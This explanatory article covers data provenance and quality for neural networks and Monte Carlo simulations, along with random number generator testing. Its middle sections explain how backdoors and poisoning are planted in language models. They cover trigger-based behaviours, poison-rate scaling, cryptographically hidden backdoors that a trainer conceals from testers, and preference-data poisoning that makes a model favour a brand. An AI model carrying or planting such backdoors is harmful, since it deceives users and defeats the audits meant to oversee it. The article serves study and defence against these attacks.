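# Trusting data inputs to neural networks and Monte Carlo simulations: provenance, poisoning and quality assurance for open models

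## What neural networks and Monte Carlo simulations take in

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets by working through examples. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and so are most programs that recognise images. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by running a model many times on randomly drawn inputs. Epidemiologists use this method to project outbreaks, and engineers use it to estimate how often a structure will fail. A wrong measurement or a doctored document rarely stops either kind of program from returning an answer or raises an error message, so trust in the answer has to rest partly on trust in the data.

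### Fitting a network to examples

The most familiar form of training needs labelled data, meaning examples with known answers. Using these examples, an algorithm adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are (NIST, 2025).

A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show the arithmetic. It multiplies its input by w, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the right answer 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, so raising w lowers the error. The training program multiplies the slope by a small number, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from w, which raises w to 1.8. The prediction is then 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. After enough repetitions, w settles at 3.

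If somebody had typed 60 instead of 6, w would have settled just as smoothly at 30, with a final error of zero.

Real networks have millions or billions of weights and take their examples in small random batches, but the step is the same. In the classic beginner's exercise, the examples are images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. Language models need no separate labels in their first training, because they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which the document already contains. The document's author therefore supplies both the example and its label. Later training adds questions with example answers, plus judgements about which of two answers is better. Judgements made by people are called human feedback, but other models now make many of these judgements.

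### Running a simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation can estimate the chance that a steel cable will fail under load. Suppose tests show that the cable's strength averages 100 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 10. The load averages 70 kilonewtons, also with a standard deviation of 10, and both follow a normal distribution. On each run, the program draws one strength and one load and checks whether the load is larger. In 10,000 runs it will count around 170 failures, so the estimated chance of failure is about 1.7%, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points from random sampling. Running the simulation a hundred times as many times would reduce the standard error to a tenth of that.

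Extra runs don't correct a wrong input, though. If the cable's true mean strength is 90, the true chance of failure is 7.9%, but with more runs, a simulation that assumes a mean of 100 will only get closer to 1.7%. Statisticians call this kind of error input uncertainty.

The random draws come from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output should look random. One old design multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. If the constants are 5, 3 and 16 and the starting value, called the seed, is 7, the first four remainders are 6, 1, 8 and 11. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Practical generators work with far larger numbers and scale them to lie between 0 and 1. The simulation treats each scaled number as a share of the distribution and looks up the value below which that share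 lies, so 0.5 becomes a cable strength of 100 and 0.16 becomes roughly 90.

A seeded generator can reproduce its random numbers on demand, whereas truly random numbers from a physical source must be stored for any later check. Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, notes that a single run of a particle physics or nuclear medicine simulation can need up to a trillion random numbers, and that researchers may want thousands of runs, which is too much to store. Neural network training uses the same generators to set the starting weights, shuffle the examples and apply dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not depend on any one of them.

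Random numbers are an input that is easy to overlook because nobody collects them. *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing* (2026) lists how people seed and parallelise generators among the reasons machine-learning studies fail to reproduce. NIST includes the generator among the code an attacker might alter.

A neural network takes in documents, labels and human feedback. A simulation takes in measured parameters, such as a cable's strength, and distributions that modellers chose and fitted to the measurements. It often also needs reference data, such as past case counts for an epidemic model, which modellers use to tune or check the output. Both depend on random numbers and the seeds used to generate them.

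### Quality, integrity and provenance

People often confuse the quality, integrity and provenance of such inputs. Data quality is how accurate, complete and suitable the data is for its use, whether or not anyone tampered with it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data since some stated point. Provenance is the record of where the data came from, who handled it and what they did to it.

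The basic tool for checking integrity is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. Anyone who has an earlier hash of the file can compute a new one and compare the two to see whether the file is still the same.

In the cable example, suppose a laboratory tests fifty samples with a gauge that reads 10 kilonewtons high, documents every step, and publishes the results with a hash. Anyone who downloads the file can check the hash and trace the numbers to a named technician. The data has integrity and provenance, but the mean strength is 100 kilonewtons when it should be 90. Next, an engineer who knows about the gauge quietly subtracts 10 from every row and passes the file on. The numbers are now right, but the file no longer matches the published hash, so the data has gained quality and lost integrity. Then somebody posts the corrected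 file anonymously on a forum with a new hash. Every later copy matches that hash and the numbers are right, so the data has integrity and quality but no provenance.

In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have studied the provenance of training data at length but have given much less attention to whether the model on a public download site is the one its owner meant to publish. They propose using digital signatures to verify this.

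### From web page to model

Tracing the provenance of a cable file involves one laboratory and a few emails, but a language model's training data contains billions of pages, each handled several times before it affects any weights. The Allen Institute for AI published the steps it used for its Olmo 3 family of models, with counts, so readers can trace a page through most of the process.

A web page's author writes it, and the site's owner controls what it displays when a crawler fetches it. The crawler often belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026) and chooses what to fetch and when. Site owners can use a machine-readable notice to tell crawlers to stay away, but the model's developer decides whether to remove old copies from the training data. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that their Swiss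 public project applies such opt-outs to earlier crawls.

From this point the developer mostly controls the data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. A program stripped out the web code and kept the text, although for part of the collection the team reused text that an earlier project had extracted. They then applied crude rules to remove pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, which the team found by comparing hashes of the text, reduced the pool to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. From each cluster of near-identical pages, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. This rule is sensible, but it means a recently altered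 page can displace its older, unaltered copies.

A classifier then scored every page for quality. It had learned what good text looks like from other people's datasets, including chat logs, so those datasets indirectly influenced which pages passed. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those that entered the pipeline. The team deliberately repeated some of the high-scoring documents.

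Pretraining, the first training on a very large general corpus, used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from the web. A shorter stage on 100 billion tokens followed, with extra mathematics, code and question-answering. Post-training then turned the result into an assistant or agent, using data that was again controlled by several parties. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, the first post-training dataset held 2.27 million prompts with answers. About 83,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 6,800 from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced project. The answers to those prompts came from DeepSeek R1, and many of the mathematics and code answers came from another model, QwQ-32B. Both are Chinese models whose developers did not publish the training data. Ettinger and colleagues can therefore trace an example in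 their dataset to the model that wrote it, but not to the data that model was trained on.

### Open weights and full openness

DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B are open-weight models, meaning that the public can download their weights (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Outsiders can run such a model, test it, study its weights and train it further, but they can't search the training data for a bad document. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists what is often missing: the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline, the order of training, the logs, the copies of the model saved during training, and the sources the developer rejected.

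A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code. Xu and colleagues also ask for recipes and "values", meaning the written principles that guide the model's behaviour. They keep a public list of their training datasets with versions and licences.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, measured the gap by scoring the documentation of 41 releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, while the 14 releases in their more open group, which corresponds roughly to "fully open", met 16.07. These averages are less informative than the individual criteria. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of the difference is built into the method, because access to data and code both places a model in the more open group and earns it points.

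| What the documentation had to provide | Open-weight releases meeting it (of 27) | More open releases meeting it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each data-processing step | 14 | 14 |
| Means to replicate the dataset | 0 | 14 |
| Access to the training code | 0 | 14 |
| Breakdown of the data by subject area | 0 | 3 |
| Breakdown of the data by language | 2 | 0 |

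Disclosure doesn't reliably improve with time. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases within a model family, the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta's first Llama report listed its data sources and the proportion of each, but the later Llama reports have no such list.

All of this measures what developers reported, which may differ from what they did. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that readers must take a model card (the description published with a model) at face value, because nothing prevents the publisher from lying. Full openness makes lying much harder, but it has limits. The training mixes released with Olmo 3 are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. The Olmo 3 team also estimates that the computing for its 32-billion-weight reasoning model would cost about $2.75 million, so most outsiders who want to check the model will search its data rather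 than retrain it.

Open-weight models also tend to pass through more hands after release. Casper and colleagues describe how they are modified and redistributed in many stages, often across jurisdictions, and warn that this makes it easier for one actor to introduce a harmful behaviour.

### Poisoning and plain error

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training or input data to alter what a model does. According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. NIST classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

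General degradation, which NIST calls "availability" poisoning, makes the whole model worse. In a 2008 study, researchers put long sequences of words from legitimate email into spam used to train a filter, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. Attacks like this are usually noticed because they lower ordinary accuracy figures.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few chosen cases and leaves its other outputs unchanged. For example, an attacker might want a malware scanner to classify one piece of malware as safe. NIST calls these attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

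A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In an early demonstration from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then mislabelled any image with the patch. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes two measures that researchers use to evaluate a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears, and clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, and a standard benchmark without the trigger will not reveal such a backdoor. Researchers have since measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model.

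Language models fit these older categories poorly. Fendley and colleagues observe that "targeted" and "untargeted" made sense for classifiers, where the harm was a wrong label, but a text generator can go wrong in less clearly defined ways, such as slipping an insult into its answers. A trigger can also be as loosely defined as a style of sentence. NIST holds that a backdoor attacker needs control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Fendley and colleagues allow for attacks where the inputs need no tampering, which seems to describe language models better, since ordinary users will supply the trigger themselves if it is a topic. Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

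Accidental error and sabotage can leave the same traces in the data. A saboteur who adds 10 to every row of an accurate cable file produces the same numbers as the faulty gauge, and the simulation gives the same 1.7%. But the gauge will be off by 10 whatever tests the engineer runs, while a saboteur who knows the tests can choose changes that pass them. A check with a good record of catching honest mistakes may therefore be of little use against an attacker. Accident and intent are probably hardest to tell apart when data is missing. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all published attacks insert or substitute text, and that hardly anyone has studied poisoning by deletion. In a pipeline that routinely discards seventy-nine of every eighty pages, one more missing page would be very hard to notice.

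## How far bad inputs can move a result in theory

No developer can check every page or measurement that goes into a model, so it matters how much damage a few bad ones can do. For simulations and simple learning methods, mathematics gives exact answers, but these rest on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

### Simulation noise and input uncertainty

Suppose a modeller fits a simulation's inputs to data, runs it R times and averages the output. The average can be wrong for two reasons, which Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, keep apart. The modeller had only finite data from which to estimate the inputs, and the system would behave randomly even if the estimates were perfect. Chen, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Distributional Input Uncertainty via Inflated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Confidence Band*, write the variance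 of the average as a sum:

variance of the average = (expected variance of one run) ÷ R + input variance

The input variance measures how much the answer would change if the modeller had collected a different sample of the same size. It does not depend on R, so only more or better data can reduce it.

A queue with one clerk shows how far a bad input can move a result. The clerk serves one customer per minute on average, and customers arrive at an average rate of 0.8 per minute. Service times and the gaps between arrivals are random and follow exponential distributions. Queueing theory gives the mean time from a customer's arrival to departure as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes.

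Now suppose the modeller knows the service rate but estimates the arrival rate from 100 recorded gaps between arrivals. The standard error of that estimate is 0.8/√100 = 0.08. The slope of the formula at 0.8 is 1/(1 − 0.8)² = 25, so a typical error in the arrival rate moves the answer by about 25 × 0.08 = 2 minutes.

Simulation noise is much smaller than the input error. If each run records one customer's time after the queue has settled, those times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, so averaging 10,000 runs reduces the noise to 0.05 minutes. The total error is then √(2² + 0.05²), or about 2.00 minutes, and even a million runs would not noticeably reduce it. Reducing the input error to 0.05 minutes would take 160,000 recorded gaps.

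The figure of 2 minutes slightly understates the possible error, because it comes from a linear approximation of the formula. An arrival rate one standard error too low gives 3.6 minutes, and one standard error too high gives 8.3. About 1.7% of samples of 100 gaps would put the arrival rate at 1 or more, in which case the simulated queue never settles. Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020) encounter the same problem with a network of four service stations in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*. They assume that the real network is stable, and note that the simulated one will be too if there is enough data, but that the data may be insufficient.

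Modellers can estimate simulation noise from the spread of their runs, but input variance is much harder to estimate because they have only one dataset. A common method is the bootstrap: draw 100 records with replacement from the 100 available, run the simulation on them, repeat, and measure how much the answer varies. Xie and colleagues note that this usually takes a few thousand resampled datasets, each with its own runs, so they fit a formula that is quick to compute to the simulation and use that instead. Their method also estimates how much of the total error comes from the inputs, so a modeller can judge whether more computing time could help.

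Where it could not, the money should be spent on data. In *Ranking and Selection with Simultaneous Input Data Collection*, Wang and Zhou (2025) work out how to divide resources between collecting data and running simulations. One of their examples is the online retailer Alibaba, whose inventory simulations need data on delivery times, which come in automatically, and on shopping habits, which specialists have to survey. The choice is harder for models with many inputs, and some, such as the epidemic model CovidSim, have hundreds.

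All of this assumes that the records are drawn from the true distribution. With the faulty cable gauge, the bootstrap would resample the same high readings and return a narrow interval around the wrong value.

### One corrupted record

Suppose the mean of a sample of 100 gaps exactly matches the true mean of 1.25 minutes. The gaps add up to 125 minutes, and the estimated arrival rate is exactly 0.8. If somebody adds 25 minutes to one gap, or the logging device drops out for that long, the mean gap rises to 1.50 minutes, the estimated arrival rate falls to 0.667, and the answer falls from 5 minutes to 3.

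One bad record in a hundred has moved the result as far as ordinary sampling error would, so an answer of 3 minutes looks unremarkable. Any check for outliers would catch the record, because a gap of over 25 minutes should almost never occur in this queue. But adding 15 seconds to every gap would produce the same mean without creating an outlier.

Errors in the other direction can distort the result more. If the log records some arrivals twice, each duplicate adds a gap of zero. Twenty-five duplicates bring the mean gap down to 1 minute, and the simulated queue grows without limit.

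The modeller could use the median gap instead. For an exponential distribution, the arrival rate is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median. The median here is 0.866 minutes, which again gives a rate of 0.8. If the corrupted gap was already above the median, adding 25 minutes to it does not change the median. If it was below, the median moves up one place in the sorted list, typically by about 0.025 minutes, and the answer drops from 5 minutes to about 4.5. Adding more than 25 minutes would not lower the answer any further.

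Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of records that someone must corrupt to push an estimate as far as they like. One record is enough to do this to the mean, however large the sample, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero, while the median's is one half. Robust averaging across the contributors to a shared model relies on the same idea.

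A high breakdown point rules out unlimited damage, but the result can still be badly wrong. If somebody makes ten of the gaps below the median very long, the median rises to 1.15 minutes and the answer falls to about 2.5, half the true value. Even when nobody has tampered with the data, using the median raises the input error of the queue estimate from 2 minutes to about 2.9, and the conversion from median to rate is right only if the gaps are exponential. For some questions a median is useless. The weakest cables in a batch are the ones that break, for example, and their strength is hard to infer from the batch's median.

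### Mixing poison into training data

Theorists usually model a poisoned training set as a mixture in which each example comes from the poison with probability ε, the poison rate, and otherwise from the clean distribution. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) ask how quickly a model gets worse on clean data as ε grows.

The model with a single weight, w, is again enough to show the basic result. Its clean example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6, and the poison pairs 2 with 60. Training on the mixture minimises

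(1 − ε)(2w − 6)² + ε(2w − 60)²

and the minimum is at w = 3 + 27ε. A poison rate of 1% moves the weight from 3 to 3.27 and produces a squared error of 0.29 on the clean example. A poison rate of 0.1% moves the weight to 3.027 and produces an error of 0.0029. With a tenth of the poison, the weight moves a tenth as far, but the clean error is a hundred times smaller.

Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any model under certain smoothness conditions. The loss functions must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near the clean solution. The clean solution must also lie at the bottom of a bowl that curves upwards in every direction, for the training loss and for the test loss alike. Then, for small ε,

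shift in the weights ≈ −ε H⁻¹g

rise in clean loss ≈ ½ε² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

Here g is the difference between the slopes of the poison loss and the clean loss at the clean solution, and H and G describe how sharply the training loss and the test loss curve. The loss rises only with the square because it is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from the minimum barely raises it.

An ordinary benchmark measures performance on clean data, which changes in proportion to the square of the poison rate ε. At a poison rate of one in 10,000, the square is one in 100 million. The multiplier in front of it may be large, but the effect will often be smaller than the difference between two unpoisoned training runs with different seeds. The weights, and any behaviour that depends on them directly, shift in proportion to ε itself.

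Real language models did not follow the square law. Halder and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with known shares of poison, which consisted of chats in which a trigger led to gibberish or to French. They compared each model with an unpoisoned model of the same architecture, training budget and schedule, and measured the relative rise in perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts text. The rise followed a power law, Cεᵃ, but the exponent a was not a whole number, drifted during training and differed between model sizes.

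This cannot happen under the smooth theorem, because analytic functions allow only whole-number powers, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail in practice. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is heavy tails, meaning that much of what there is to learn is in rare or extreme examples.

Their argument starts with a learner that limits the influence of extreme examples at some threshold, τ. A high threshold keeps more of the genuine rare signal but gives poison more leverage. If the loss of signal shrinks like τ^(−β) and the poison's leverage grows like ε·τ^γ, the two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β + γ)). The rise in clean loss then scales as ε^(2β/(β + γ)). This exponent need not be a whole number and is always below 2.

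Halder and colleagues argue that the length of training acts as such a threshold for language models, although nobody sets one explicitly. Some combinations of weights settle quickly during training, while others, where the loss surface is nearly flat, settle very slowly. Longer training fits more of the slow combinations, which capture rare patterns in clean data but are also where poisoned data can shift the weights furthest.

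They present this as a hypothesis, with some evidence. In a model of 168 million parameters, they found the heavy-tailed pattern of flat directions that the argument requires, with a tail exponent of about 0.33. Their simplest formula would convert that to a ≈ 1.14. If that is roughly right, a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage to clean performance about 14-fold instead of 100-fold, so light poisoning does more damage than the smooth theory predicts. Detecting that damage still requires comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the poison, which somebody who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have.

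It is also unclear whether the power law holds at lower poison rates. The experiments used higher rates than backdoor studies, which have planted backdoors with a few hundred documents. In a simplified model that Halder and colleagues can solve exactly, the exponent depends on how much data there is for each feature the model has to learn. With a tail parameter of 2, the exponent is 1 when data is ample and 0.5 when it is scarce. Clean examples of every feature dilute the poison when data is ample, but when it is scarce, one poisoned record can affect a feature that has almost no clean examples to offset it. By analogy, a topic that only a handful of web pages discuss may be much easier to poison than an average over the whole corpus suggests.

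### Guarantees by partition and vote

A developer can also design training so that a few records provably cannot change an answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash of each record to assign it to one of k groups, trains a separate sub-model on each group, and returns the sub-models' most common answer.

Suppose 250 sub-models classify a photograph of a road sign. "Stop" gets 141 votes, "yield" gets 90, and the other 19 are split among other signs. Each poisoned record is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote, and each changed vote narrows the lead by at most two. After 25 changes the count is at worst 116 to 115, and "stop" still wins. The guarantee holds for any 25 records, whatever an attacker puts in them, and it doesn't require knowing which records are bad or whether any are.

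The count covers records that an attacker adds or deletes. Altering a record counts twice, because it removes the old version from one group and may add the new version to another, so the same vote withstands only 12 alterations. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that *Deep Partition Aggregation* defends against both triggerless attacks and backdoors, as long as the trigger does not already fool sub-models trained on clean data.

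The proof requires that each record affect nothing outside its own group. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples and fixed the random seed, so that each sub-model depended only on its own group's data. The code they borrowed rescaled images using constants computed from the whole training set, so they recomputed the constants for each group.

The method loses accuracy because each sub-model learns from only a small share of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of records that could be added or deleted with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

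| Dataset (training images) | Sub-models | Accuracy without poison | Records withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (60,000) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

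A vote among k sub-models can withstand at most k/2 bad records, so a strong guarantee requires splitting the data into many groups. On the harder tasks, though, smaller groups made the sub-models so weak that the guarantee shrank too. The results are much better if only the labels are suspect, because every sub-model can then learn from all the images. In that setting, 1,000 sub-models withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 at 89% accuracy.

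*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can tolerate poisoned ones only up to a number proportional to N/n. Splitting the data into groups just large enough to learn from reaches that limit, up to a constant factor, so there may not be a fundamentally better method.

Recent work has mostly tried to use fewer groups or recover the lost accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows that checking how easily each sub-model's vote can change, instead of assuming that one bad label flips it, gives stronger guarantees with far fewer sub-models. The proof covers changed labels and very wide networks. For networks that classify the nodes of a graph, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure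 Poisoning* (2026) reports that letting sub-models label extra data for one another restores accuracy to 70–80%.

Splitting the training data among sub-models that vote suits large language models much less well. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens among 250 sub-models would give each about 24 billion, fewer than Halder and colleagues used for a model with 1.29 billion parameters. Generating a single token would mean running all 250. Even a unanimous vote would withstand at most 125 bad documents out of the 3.15 billion web documents in the training mix, and one person can easily publish more than 125 pages.

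The usual data pipeline would also invalidate the proof, because removing near-duplicates and scoring pages with a quality classifier both let one record affect more than one group.

The method looks more feasible for post-training, where datasets are smaller. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an experiment with OLMo-1B, a small open model, in which 20 sub-models voted on every token. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data recording which of two answers is better, to make the model favour a chosen name or topic, such as Starbucks. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, depending on the target and sampling settings, and less than 3% of the time against the vote.

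The theorem does not explain this large improvement. With 10% of the data poisoned, almost every group contains some poison, and 20 sub-models can guarantee an answer against at most ten poisoned records. The vote may have helped because each sub-model had only a twentieth as many poisoned examples to learn from.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

So far the attacker has controlled some records and the trainer has been honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer. For example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With this key, it can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

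Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a trainer can hide the backdoor from every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. They give two kinds of construction, which differ in what the tester may look at.

One backdoor works for any model and relies on digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anybody can verify with a public key. The trainer adds a verification step to the network that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the added step controls the output. A tester who can only query the model won't find an input on which it differs from the honest version, because that would require forging a signature. Even somebody who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one. The proof assumes only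 that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. A tester who reads the weights can see the verification step but still can't trigger the backdoor.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The trainer draws those weights from a distribution that contains a secret direction, and no efficient test can tell this distribution from the usual one. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, which post-quantum cryptography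 also assumes. For the other, it assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. This backdoor is easier to steal than the first, because anybody who sees one triggered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

Modern language models have many layers, and training changes all of them, so the second construction does not carry over directly. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The signature backdoor can survive it, because they show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, has no effect on it. The first attempt to fine-tune a model built entirely this way would expose the tampering, but a trainer could avoid this by protecting only the part that holds the backdoor.

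For open models, the result about random numbers is the more troubling one. A trainer could publish the weights, data, code and seed, and anyone who reran the training would get the same model with the same backdoor. Randomness that the trainer did not choose would help. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply it, or that several servers could generate it jointly, with a method that needs only one of them to be honest.

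None of this gives the same power to an outsider who controls only some of the data. An outsider can't add a verification step to the network or choose the seed, and must rely on someone else's training run to learn the trigger from examples. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably be detectable, because it tends to leave statistical traces, but they don't prove it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. It proves that a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

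Kaneko tested this on four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger was a large number in one secret position, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. The models had memorised most of their poisoned examples but had learned no rule that worked on new ones.

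The theorem doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs, and not just the labels, to a secret key. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have. Kaneko tried to obtain them from the backdoored model with an existing search tool. This worked as well as knowing the true labels when the trigger required one or two particular strings of text, but most attempts failed when it required ten strings at once.

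## Experiments on random numbers and simulation parameters

Researchers can measure how much an input matters by changing only that input and rerunning the program. This is easy with random numbers, because swapping one generator for another takes only a few lines of code. Measured parameters are harder to study, since a large simulation may have hundreds of them.

### What makes a generator bad

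The small generator described earlier is a linear congruential generator with multiplier a = 5, added number c = 3 and divisor m = 16. From the seed 7, it outputs 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, and then repeats. Even and odd numbers alternate, and every number from 0 to 15 appears exactly once per cycle. Sixteen truly random draws from the same range would avoid a repeat only about once in a million attempts.

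Practical generators have the same weaknesses on a larger scale. Coddington (1993) notes in *Analysis of Random Number Generators Using Monte Carlo Simulation* that the last binary digits of their output are highly correlated and that a 32-bit version repeats after at most 2³² numbers, which a workstation of the time could use up in minutes.

Some generators also have patterns that link consecutive numbers. RANDU, a generator from the 1960s, uses a = 65,539, c = 0 and m = 2³¹. Since 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, its square equals 6 × 65,539 − 9 plus a multiple of 2³¹. So if x, y and z are three consecutive outputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then z − 6y + 9x is always a whole number. It must lie strictly between −6 and 10, so it has only 15 possible values. Plotted as points in space, the triples therefore fall on 15 planes, as Savory shows in *Poor Statistical Qualities for the RANDU Random Number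 Generator*. A simulation that uses three consecutive numbers to pick a position would never pick one between the planes.

Statistical tests check for such patterns. Each test computes a quantity from the generator's output, such as the number of repeats, and converts it to a p-value between 0 and 1. Truly random numbers give p-values spread evenly over that range, so a value very close to 0 or 1 is suspicious. The standard collection is TestU01, a software library that L'Ecuyer and Simard introduced in *TestU01* (2007). It has three batteries of increasing severity: SmallCrush with 10 tests, Crush with 96 and BigCrush with 106, according to OCaml's *package testu01*. Some tests produce several results, so Crush yields 144 results and BigCrush about 160.

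Even a perfect generator will occasionally fail when there are many test results. Antunes (2025) calculates the probability in *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies*. If a p-value below 0.001 or above 0.999 counts as a failure, each result has a 0.2% chance of failing, and the chance of at least one failure in 160 is 1 − 0.998¹⁶⁰, or 27.4%.

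Antunes ran BigCrush on 896 streams of numbers from each of several generators, in their original versions and as built into machine-learning libraries. About 30% of the streams from PCG and Philox, two modern generators whose designers say they pass BigCrush, failed at least one test. This hardly challenges the designers' claim, though Antunes presents it that way, because a perfect generator would average 0.32 failures per stream, and the original versions of PCG and Philox averaged 0.33 and 0.38. Neither had any failures with the most extreme p-values, those beyond 10⁻¹⁵. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, failed the same two tests on every stream. The more useful finding is that the TensorFlow library's copy of Philox had 35 extreme failures across its 896 streams, while the original had none.

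### Good generators, wrong answers

Passing such tests does not guarantee a correct simulation. The best-known demonstration used the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Physicists know the exact energy of the two-dimensional version, so they can check a simulation against it. When Alan Ferrenberg was preparing to simulate the three-dimensional model, he first tried his program on the two-dimensional one and got the wrong answer, Science News recounts in *The Bias of Random-Number Generators*.

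The program used the Wolff algorithm, which builds a cluster of spins and then flips them all at once. It starts from a random spin and adds each neighbour pointing the same way if the next random number falls below a threshold. It repeats this for the neighbours of each added spin until the cluster stops growing. Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong reported in *Monte Carlo simulations* (1992) that subtle correlations in "high quality" generators made this method return incorrect results. Europhysics News (1993) explained that two newer generators gave significantly wrong answers, while a linear congruential generator with known defects gave the right ones.

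One of the two was R250, which makes each new number by comparing the binary digits of the numbers 103 and 250 places back, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If both earlier numbers start with a run of zeros, so does the new one, so two small numbers always produce a third. In the Wolff algorithm, small numbers make clusters grow, so a large cluster can affect the growth of a later one, which should be independent of it. Mertens and Bauke (2004), in *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators*, explain more generally that once the earlier numbers are skewed, the rule adds too little new unpredictability.

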